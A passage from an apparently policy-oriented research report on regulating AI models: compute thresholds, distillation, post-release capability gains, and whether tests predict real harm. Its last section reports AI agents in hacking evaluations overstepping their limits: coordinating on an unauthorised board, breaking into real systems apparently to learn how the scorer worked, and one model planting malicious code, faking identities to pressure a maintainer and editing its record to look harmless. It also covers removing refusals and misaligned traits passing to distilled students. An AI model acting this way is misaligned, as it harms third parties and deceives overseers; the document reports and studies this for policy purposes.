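The behavioural method can therefore flag a model that has become less useful while missing one that has lost its refusals. Experiments on Llama 2 in 2024 had already shown how little it can take to remove refusals, which fell from 100% to about 1%. The compute rule misses both changes, but a company can apply it before training starts and without running any tests. Slaughter and May note that the one-third rule is only indicative, and the Commission's general principle also mentions systemic risk, so a small but dangerous modification may still count as significant.

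Pacchiardi and colleagues hope that easily measured quantities such as compute, cost or the amount of data might eventually predict behavioural change. They propose varying each quantity across many tuning runs, measuring how ability changes, and setting a threshold only if the quantity predicts those changes. The Canadian results are discouraging for safety behaviour. Llama's compliance differed by 9 points between runs with identical compute and data, and rose far less when the model was trained on its own answers to the same questions. Any threshold for a change in refusals would have to exceed the differences that random seeds alone produce.

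For open-weight models, a regulator can avoid part of this problem by assuming from the start that someone will remove the refusals. If it classifies the original model by a worst-case estimate, that classification already covers a later version without refusals. New tests can then focus on modifications that add capability beyond that estimate.

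## Distillation

In distillation, a student model trains on material supplied by another model, the teacher. This can pass on a wide range of abilities with little computation, whereas fine-tuning usually teaches a model something narrow. Developers routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own products. Meta, for example, trained its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models partly on the output of a larger one called Behemoth, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*.

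### What a student learns from

In the simplest version, the teacher answers a large number of prompts and the student trains on the answers as if they were ordinary text. Anyone with paid access to the teacher can do this. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are more valuable because they show the student the intermediate steps, so many developers hide that reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a way around this in which the model is shown a finished answer and asked to write out the reasoning that could have led to it.

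A developer with the teacher's weights can also use its output probabilities. At each point in a text the student minimises

loss = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to each possible next token v. After "The capital of Australia is", ordinary text offers one continuation, Canberra. A teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%, so the student also learns which mistake is the tempting one. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

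The student benefits from the teacher's training without repeating it. *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's January 2025 report on a reasoning model it has since replaced, compared distillation with direct reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and separately fine-tuned the same base model on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. On a competition mathematics test, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% and the fine-tuned model scored 72.6%.

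Two students with the same training compute can therefore differ widely if one had a better teacher. In its *Issue Brief* (2026) on unauthorised distillation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, attributes a student's capability partly to how many of the teacher's outputs its developer obtained and partly to the compute available for training on them. The teacher's contribution, like differences in method between companies, falls mostly into ε, so lowering the threshold every year doesn't correct for it.

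### Counting the teacher

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. By the approximation C ≈ 6PD, this takes 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the European and the American thresholds. The teacher then writes 1 trillion tokens of answers, and the company keeps half of them. Writing a token takes about 2P operations, a third of the compute needed to train on it, so writing the answers takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Finally, the company trains a student with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, including the answers it kept, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

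The student's legal status depends on which of these figures a regulator adds up.

| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10^23 | none |
| The student's training, multiplied by 10 | 6 × 10^24 | none |
| The student's training and all the private answers | 2.6 × 10^24 | none |
| The student's training and the teacher's probabilities for all 5 trillion tokens | 1.06 × 10^25 | EU |
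| The student's training, the private answers and the teacher's training | 1.83 × 10^26 | EU and American |

The third row follows the European Commission's guidelines. In the fourth row, the company uses probabilities instead of written answers, so the teacher has to process everything the student reads. The guidelines don't mention this case, but their general rule of counting all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities probably covers it. Erben and colleagues would explicitly count the teacher's compute in this case, but not the compute used to generate written answers, because a developer can reuse those answers for other models. Under either approach, the choice between written answers and probabilities can decide whether the student exceeds the EU threshold, and a student that exceeds it may not be more capable than one that doesn't.

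Total compute is also harder to calculate for a company that distils someone else's closed model. The company has to include the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, does not mention distillation in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It recommends that developers report compute separately for each model unless they trained the models at least partly together. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, read this as permission to leave out the teacher's compute and object that it creates a "distillation loophole". They would count all the compute a project used, which gives the last row of the table. They credited a draft from the Commission with counting teachers' compute, but the final guidelines of July 2025 do not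 count it.

Counting the teacher's compute closes the loophole but causes many false alarms. If the same company distills a 100-million-parameter model to correct spelling on a phone, that model also inherits 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Casper and colleagues exclude resources that were already openly available, so a student of an open-weight teacher would have a low total even if it learned just as much.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes a compromise: assume that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. The second row uses this assumption, and the student still falls below the threshold. A single multiplier is easy to apply, but it can't be right for both a poor teacher and an excellent one.

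New York's original distillation clause, since removed, did not require such calculations. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it covered smaller models with capabilities similar to their frontier teacher's, but only if they cost at least $5 million. If a chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and costs $2 an hour, the student and the answers in the example cost about $3.6 million, so the clause would not have covered that student either.

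Casper and colleagues also ask for an itemised report, which would be more useful. With separate figures for the student's training, the teacher's training and the teacher's answers, an agency could fit capability to all three and learn how much each one matters. Until agencies can do this, they would do better to test students of frontier teachers than to compare a number for each student with a threshold.

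### Familiar benchmarks and wider ability

Test scores may mean something different for a student model, even though they are the obvious replacement for compute as a risk indicator. DeepSeek distilled R1 into models of several sizes and reported these scores.

| Benchmark | R1 (teacher) | 32B student | 7B student | 1.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 92.8% | 83.9% |
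| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 49.1% | 33.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 37.6% | 16.9% |

The smallest student reaches 86% of its teacher's score on the mathematics test but only 26% of it on programming. Its score on the science questions is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. An agency that looked only at the mathematics score would think this 1.5-billion-parameter model had nearly caught up with one of the best reasoning models of the day.

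Some of this is a ceiling effect, because R1 scored close to the maximum on MATH-500. The students are also much smaller than R1, and small models do worse on hard tests however their developers train them. So the table shows that a student can score close to its teacher on one test and far below it on another, but it doesn't show that distillation causes the difference.

Earlier experiments suggest the same. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found the results comparable to ChatGPT, but the models improved little or not at all on tasks the training answers didn't cover. Erben and colleagues describe another 2023 case, in which tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on synthetic data raised its score on school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original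 training compute. They add that small models still seem less flexible than larger ones across different kinds of problem.

All these models are long out of date, and current students learn from far more varied material. An agency could settle the question for current models by pairing each student with an undistilled model with the same score on familiar benchmarks, then giving both new tasks. If the students do worse as a group, the familiar benchmarks overstate their ability, and students need a separate cut-off.

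The error would usually be a false alarm, since the student is weaker than it looks. But a general index would underestimate a skill that the developer chose to copy. For example, it could miss the hacking ability of a student trained mainly on a teacher's hacking sessions.

### Safety behaviour and hidden traits

Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum raises the same concern, but neither reports a measurement. The reasoning is plausible because a student model can copy refusals only if its training data contain some, and someone collecting solutions to programming problems has no reason to collect refusals. Some safeguards, such as filters on a company's servers, are also outside the model, so distillation would not transfer them.

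Distillation can also remove safety behaviour that the student already had. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Llama model distilled from R1 was less safe than the Llama model it started from. Ordinary fine-tuning does similar damage. Neither the teacher's refusal rate nor the original model's therefore reliably predicts the student's safety, so evaluators have to test the student itself.

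Students can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a version of GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose the owl 12% of the time and the student more than 60%. Training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

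In the more worrying version, the researchers used a teacher they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code. They also deleted numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs usually moves the student's other behaviour closer to the teacher's, and never further away, whatever the data are about. If a company trains its own base model on a rival's answers, the model probably can't inherit traits this way, although it can still copy any behaviour visible in the text. The risk is much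 higher when a company trains a model on the outputs of an earlier version of the same model.

Later work suggests that the transfer is also fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced most of it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Excluding those tokens from training largely stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts often did too. But to find the tokens, a developer has to know which trait to look for. A regulator therefore can't certify a student model by inspecting its training data, and it is worth asking for a record of which model wrote the data and which base model that teacher was built from.

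### Reported campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, and some had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

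A campaign of this size would barely affect a compute count. If each exchange held 2,000 tokens, training a student with 30 billion parameters on all of them once would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding the compute used by a teacher with a trillion parameters brings the total to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, still under 1% of the EU threshold.

In June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had run the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not replied when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. They quoted a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to hold China back. In July, researchers objected to US claims that Moonshot had used distillation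 to build its Kimi K3 model, pointing to a lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*.

On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity among more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people connected with Moonshot. It also reports that Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation. Further claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek relied on GPT-6 Astra come from anonymous sources, and nobody has published records confirming them.

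Some distillation is undisputed because researchers publish it. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* summarises a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. In one case from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples for training a Qwen model. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is ordinary practice and that China would act if theft were proven.

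The accusers have a commercial interest, and only they hold the account records. Even if every attribution is right, the records show what data the distillers collected, not how much it improved the student model. To measure the improvement, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers, and none of the accused has reason to publish such a test. Anthropic says its newer safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. That drop might have served as a natural experiment, but the distillers reportedly moved to OpenAI's models.

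Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, which still makes sense when models may be distilled. Distillation, better methods or under-reported compute could each explain the performance, and the agency needs to test the model in all three cases.

### The lag of open-weight models

Most of the accused companies release open-weight models. Even without knowing whether those models are distilled, one can check how well general scores predict hacking ability by comparing how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on each measure. If a closed model first reaches some score in January and an open-weight model first reaches it in April, the lag at that score is three months. Lags in months can be compared across indexes with different units, and rescaling an index doesn't change them.

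If open-weight models trail by the same number of months on a general index and on hacking tasks, the index is a fair guide to their hacking ability. It overstates the danger from them if they trail further on hacking, and understates it if they trail less.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were an average of about three months behind the best models on its general index, the ECI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested DeepSeek's models a month earlier and found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. That suggests a longer lag on hacking, but the gap in tasks solved can't be converted directly into months, and DeepSeek's results may not represent other companies' open-weight models.

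Results from 2026 are mixed. Kassianik and colleagues ran the Cybench hacking tasks under a dollar budget, and DeepSeek v4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 and came fairly close to GPT-5.5. But Cybench is nearly saturated, so it can't show a large gap between strong models. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, so an open-weight model on the trend would then have been about seven months behind it.

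To check this properly, an agency could fit hacking scores to general scores using only closed models, then use the fit to predict hacking scores for open-weight models. Suppose it predicts 60% for an open-weight model that scores 45%. A cut-off calibrated on closed models would flag that model too early, so the agency would run a test sooner than necessary but wouldn't miss a dangerous model. The agency couldn't identify the cause from the 15-point shortfall alone, since distillation, less training on hacking tasks and training aimed at popular benchmarks could all produce it. The shortfall might also be temporary, because anyone with the weights can add the missing training.

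## Capability gains after release

A released model can become more capable without further training. In a hypothetical example made up of ordinary steps, a developer releases an open-weight model in January that solves 10% of the tasks in a hacking test. In March, a programmer publishes a scaffold that keeps notes between steps and restarts failed attempts. In June, someone connects the model to a scanner for known software vulnerabilities. By September, users have shared prompts that suit the model, and cheaper computing lets a small group use ten times as much computing on each task. The model may now solve 25% of the tasks, although its parameters haven't changed.

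Some of these gains were possible on the day of release, but the testers missed them. Others became possible only after somebody built the necessary tool. An agency that retests the model measures only the two kinds combined.

Newer models may speed up capability gains in older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a builder model writes the scaffold for a target model. The builder tests the scaffold on a random 2% of a benchmark's questions, then rewrites it to raise the score. If this approach also works for hacking, each new frontier model could improve many older ones, and users would no longer need the skill to build a good scaffold.

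### Updates under the same name

Providers sometimes retrain a hosted model and keep its name, so a tester who records only the name can mistake the effect of new weights for the effect of a better scaffold. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same simple scaffold. The newer version scored 33.1% on the software repairs of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 26.9% for the older one. On the Cybench hacking tasks, it scored 20% compared with 15%, a difference of only two tasks out of 40.

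The difference matters because a provider can test an update before customers get it, which it can't do with a stranger's scaffold.

A tester can separate the two by rerunning the original tasks with the original scaffold and settings. If the score has changed by more than chance would explain, the provider has probably changed the weights or the way it runs the model. The tester then tries the new scaffold on the same version, and any further rise is a post-deployment gain. This requires a version that doesn't change. Starace could choose dated versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but Google offered no dated version of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With an open-weight model, the tester can keep a copy of the weights.

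### Estimates from 2023

The first broad estimate of such gains came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each improvement into training compute:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model that does equally well without the improvement. For example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising one. This combination beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26.

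Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as using more than 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Any fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A fivefold gain would let a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP match one trained at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, though often only on a narrow set of tasks.

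Several of these techniques change the weights, so they don't show what an unchanged model can gain. Among those that don't, asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. With an elaborate scaffold, GPT-3.5 outperformed a plainly prompted GPT-4 on short programming problems. This was a gain of more than 10, but it used about 80 times as much inference compute.

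These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used had reasons to pick benchmarks that made their methods look good. A large ratio can also mean that extra training compute hardly improves performance on a benchmark. One of their fits gave a gain of 1.2 million, which they took as a sign that the method had failed. For many agents the ratio has no meaning, because a bare model can't browse the web or run code however much compute is used to train it.

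The figures are also a poor guide to how much today's models can still gain. Most leading models already reason at length, so prompting them to do so adds much less than it did in 2023.

### One model at 33% and 62%

Pimpale and colleagues give a more direct comparison, though it also uses a long-superseded model. Their scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two command shells and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. The model solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best scaffold on the benchmark's public leaderboard known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%.

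The best scaffolds typically gave models more tools or more inference compute. Many also had instructions written for this benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues call their set-up low elicitation and the leaderboard results high elicitation.

An agency can use a gap like this to set a safety margin, the distance it keeps between a measured score and its danger line. It has to choose whether to treat the gap as a difference or a ratio, and that choice can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose a different model scores 10% on a hacking test, and the agency considers 20% dangerous. The step from 33% to 62.2% is a rise of 29 percentage points, and adding that to the model's score gives 39%. The same step is a 1.9-fold increase, and multiplying the model's score by 1.9 gives 19%, just below the danger line.

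Log-odds are a better choice than either. If p is the success rate, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

which is −0.71 at 33% and 0.50 at 62.2%, a gain of about 1.2. A score of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Adding 1.2 gives about −0.99, which converts back to 27%, so a danger line at 20% would have been crossed.

Reversing the calculation gives a cut-off for the original test. The log-odds of 20% are −1.39, and subtracting 1.2 gives about −2.59, which is a score of about 7%. With this margin, the agency should treat any model that scores above 7% at release as potentially dangerous.

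Using log-odds keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%. It also matches the curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a fixed gain in capability adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark.

### Why one pair is a weak basis

The margin of 1.2 comes from one model on one benchmark, and other comparisons give very different margins. The next table applies the same calculation to forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026 and to the GAIA scores from Starace's scaffold experiment. For GAIA, it compares the simple ReAct scaffold with each model's best scaffold, counting crashed runs as wrong.

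| Comparison | Scores | Gain in log-odds | A model at 10% would reach | Cut-off for a danger line at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% to 62.2% | 1.21 | 27% | 7.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, forecast | 54% to 87% | 1.74 | 39% | 4.2% |
| Cybench, forecast | 55% to 66% | 0.46 | 15% | 13.6% |
| GAIA Level 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% to 86.0% | 1.00 | 23% | 8.5% |
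| GAIA Level 2, GPT-5.5 | 76.4% to 82.2% | 0.36 | 14% | 14.9% |

The Cybench figure is the only one about hacking, and it would leave the model below the danger line. But Pimpale and colleagues think the gap is small because people had put far less effort into getting good results on Cybench, so it may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could gain. The forecasts were only roughly right. The best SWE-bench Verified score in early 2026 was 80.9%, compared with a forecast of 87%. On Cybench, the high-elicitation forecast was 90% in December 2026, but GPT-5.5 has already reached 94%.

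None of these rows measures a gain over time. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores show only how much a simple scaffold missed compared with the best one available at the time. An agency that already tests with excellent scaffolds needs a smaller allowance for what its tests miss, but it still needs an allowance for techniques invented later.

The same improvement can also produce different log-odds gains on different benchmarks. On the Epoch index, scores rise about 2.5 times as steeply on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML. An improvement that adds 1.2 to the log-odds on WeirdML would therefore add about 3 on ARC-AGI, enough to raise a model's score from 10% to nearly 70%.

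This kind of margin doesn't work for a score of zero, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and adding 1.2 leaves them unchanged. The tester first has to resolve any refusals or missing tools, or use easier tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds.

### What better data would look like

An agency could get a better margin by keeping a panel of fixed models from several developers and repeating dangerous-capability tests on them every six months. Each time, it would rerun the original scaffold as a check, then use the best scaffolds, tools and budgets available on that date. This would give a range of gains for each length of time since release.

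Suppose ten models gain an average of 0.8 in log-odds after a year, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If gains are roughly normal, a margin of about 1.46 would cover 95% of similar models, and a danger line at 20% would need a cut-off of 5.5%. Ten models give only a rough estimate of the average and spread, so a careful agency would raise the margin to about 1.57, which lowers the cut-off to 5%.

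With a cut-off that low, the agency would need to test many tasks. On 40 tasks, 5% is two tasks, and a model that would solve 10% of such tasks on average has about a 22% chance of solving two or fewer and being missed.

Newer models may also gain more from repeated answers than the older ones in the panel, as they did from extra tokens on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found no consistent trend, however. The rank correlation between release date and this gain ranged from −0.47 to 0.33, with six models in each comparison. As with token budgets, an agency can check for this by leaving out the newest generation when it sets the margin.

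### Published results that trail the frontier

Estimating these gains from existing research would take less work, but many published evaluations don't record enough to make that possible. They also tend to test old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader today would think it was about.

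One study used a language model to screen 112,303 records of papers from 2022 to early 2026, and found 18,574 that tested named language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields. For the 12,668 papers it could analyse, the study compared the best model tested with the best model available on the estimated test date. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch index, about half the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and was widening by about 4 points a year.

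The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give their test dates. Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed that tests took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that stated a usable date and could be scored, the median was 3.52 points. This figure depends least on assumed dates, but these papers may be more careful than average in other ways, so the typical gap could be larger.

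Papers also often omit the settings they used to test a model. Among papers with readable full text, only 21% of those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning reported whether reasoning was switched on, and only about 6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether it had any. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test later and measure how much the model has improved.

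Gringras and Salahshoor stress that a finding from a model behind the frontier may still hold, because a newer model might fail the same task. Their 10.45-point gap compares different models, so an agency shouldn't use it as a safety margin for a model whose weights stay the same. It is better used as a warning about published failures, since a 2026 paper reporting that "AI" can't do something dangerous may have tested a 2024 model without tools.

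They propose a 13-item checklist for authors, which includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning setting, tools and scaffold. An agency would need the same details for its panel.

### Buffers and re-testing in company frameworks

Companies could build safety margins into their frontier safety frameworks, which set danger thresholds for their models and describe how the companies will respond when a model reaches one. In an early example from 2023, described by Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if a model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and considered a danger threshold met if the model passed half the tasks. If the real concern is a model that succeeds half the time, the 10% rule is a buffer of about 2.2 in log-odds, larger than any gain in the table above.

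These frameworks now have some legal weight. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it.

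In a study published in December 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. The researchers think that thresholds should include safety margins and that companies should update their safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if the model hasn't changed.

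Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less for setting numerical capability thresholds, so most gave little basis for a margin. If a company defines danger only as "meaningful uplift", nobody can calculate how far below the threshold a model is.

Few companies committed to tracking capability gains that come from outside changes, such as better-equipped attackers or the falling cost of getting more out of a model. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on this measure. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it also considers evidence that doesn't come from testing the model. Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse. Scores for how rigorously companies promised to test their models' capabilities varied more, from 64% for Anthropic to 0% for Cohere.

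The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may be more or less than what they do, and grading the frameworks took considerable judgement. Companies also revise their frameworks, so the scores apply only to the versions that Stelling and colleagues read. Still, a regulator can hold a company only to the commitments in its framework, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague one.

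A framework also needs a rule for when to retest. If a company retests only after further training, it will catch gains from its own updates but miss all of the January model's gains, since that model's weights never changed. Retesting on fixed dates catches both kinds of gain, though sometimes late. Using a serious attacker's tools and budget in the first test brings the result closer to what the model can later do, but can't account for scaffolds written after the test.

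The date of the next test can depend on how close the model is to the danger line. If log-odds rise by r a month, the time until a model reaches the line is

months = (log-odds of the danger line − log-odds of the score) / r

If the rate were 0.1 a month (an invented figure), a model at 10% would reach a 20% threshold in about 8 months, and a model at 5% would reach it in about 16. A company could reasonably retest the first model after four months and the second after eight. A single interval for all models would be simpler to enforce, but it would have to be short enough for the models closest to the threshold.

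Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer needs a smaller margin if it monitors how customers use a model and can stop dangerous uses. That works for a hosted model, but a developer can't recall copies of an open-weight model if a later test reveals a danger, so the initial margin has to cover the whole time that people might use the model. At 0.1 a month for three years, the margin would be 3.6, and a danger line at 20% would need a cut-off of about 0.7%. Gains may well slow down before then, but even with half that margin, the cut-off would be about 4%, or fewer than two tasks on a 40-task test.

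## Whether test results predict harm outside the test

A safety margin allows for how much a model's test results may later improve, but regulators want to prevent harm outside the test. Such harm also depends on who uses the model, what obstacles they face, and what the model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. The most direct evidence comes from a laboratory trial with human participants and from several incidents in the summer of 2026.

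### Novices in a laboratory

By mid-2025, leading models were outscoring experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. If those scores predicted how much a model helps a beginner, beginners with a model should have done far better in the lab than beginners without one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

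The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Participants received objectives but no protocols. Seventy-seven could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use the internet but no language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

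The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though chance could explain that gap. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

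After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with both no help and a good deal of help.

The main result supports only limited conclusions. Experts and forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. The trial contradicts the 27% forecast, because only four of the 77 people with models succeeded, which makes a true rate much above 13% unlikely. But it doesn't rule out the predicted relative benefit, because the forecasts imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

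Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models with high benchmark scores didn't give novices a clearer benefit. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Some of the skills are also physical, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A biology benchmark may therefore better predict how much a model helps a trained scientist than how much it helps a beginner.

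The trial can't show how closely the help novices get from a model tracks its benchmark score. Participants could switch freely among several strong models, so the trial covers roughly one benchmark score, which isn't enough to estimate how help changes with the score. A better design would give separate groups models with clearly different benchmark scores and have every group do the same tasks in the same laboratory.

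The trial also provides little evidence about later models. Participants started with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist yet. Hong and colleagues point out that newer biology systems make fewer mistakes with sequences, and such mistakes were one of the main weaknesses in the trial. Fixing one weak step can greatly raise the chance of completing a task. In an invented example, a novice has a 70%, a 10% and a 60% chance of succeeding at three steps in a row, so the chance of finishing is about 4%. Raising the middle figure to 50% lifts that chance to 21%. A modest rise in a benchmark score could therefore go with a large rise in completed work, or with none.

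Several companies had already added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The trial suggests that this may have been a false alarm about novices, but its results are too imprecise to show that the companies were wrong.

### From hacking ranges to real systems

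Hacking tests resemble the real activity more closely, since an agent can do the work itself without a person to carry out physical steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. In spring 2026, it found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish.

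In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

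AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes its own incident two weeks later, during 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge on one of two ranges. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, trying to plant malicious code in software that other people install. It created fake identities to press an open-source project's maintainer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

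Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models with accidental internet access broke into a real website because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional company.

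These break-ins are good evidence that hacking ability carries over from simulated networks to at least some real ones, but weaker evidence about ordinary use. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI partly agrees, since it never told the agents to avoid such attacks, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But other agents went outside the challenge even when they had what they needed to solve it legitimately.

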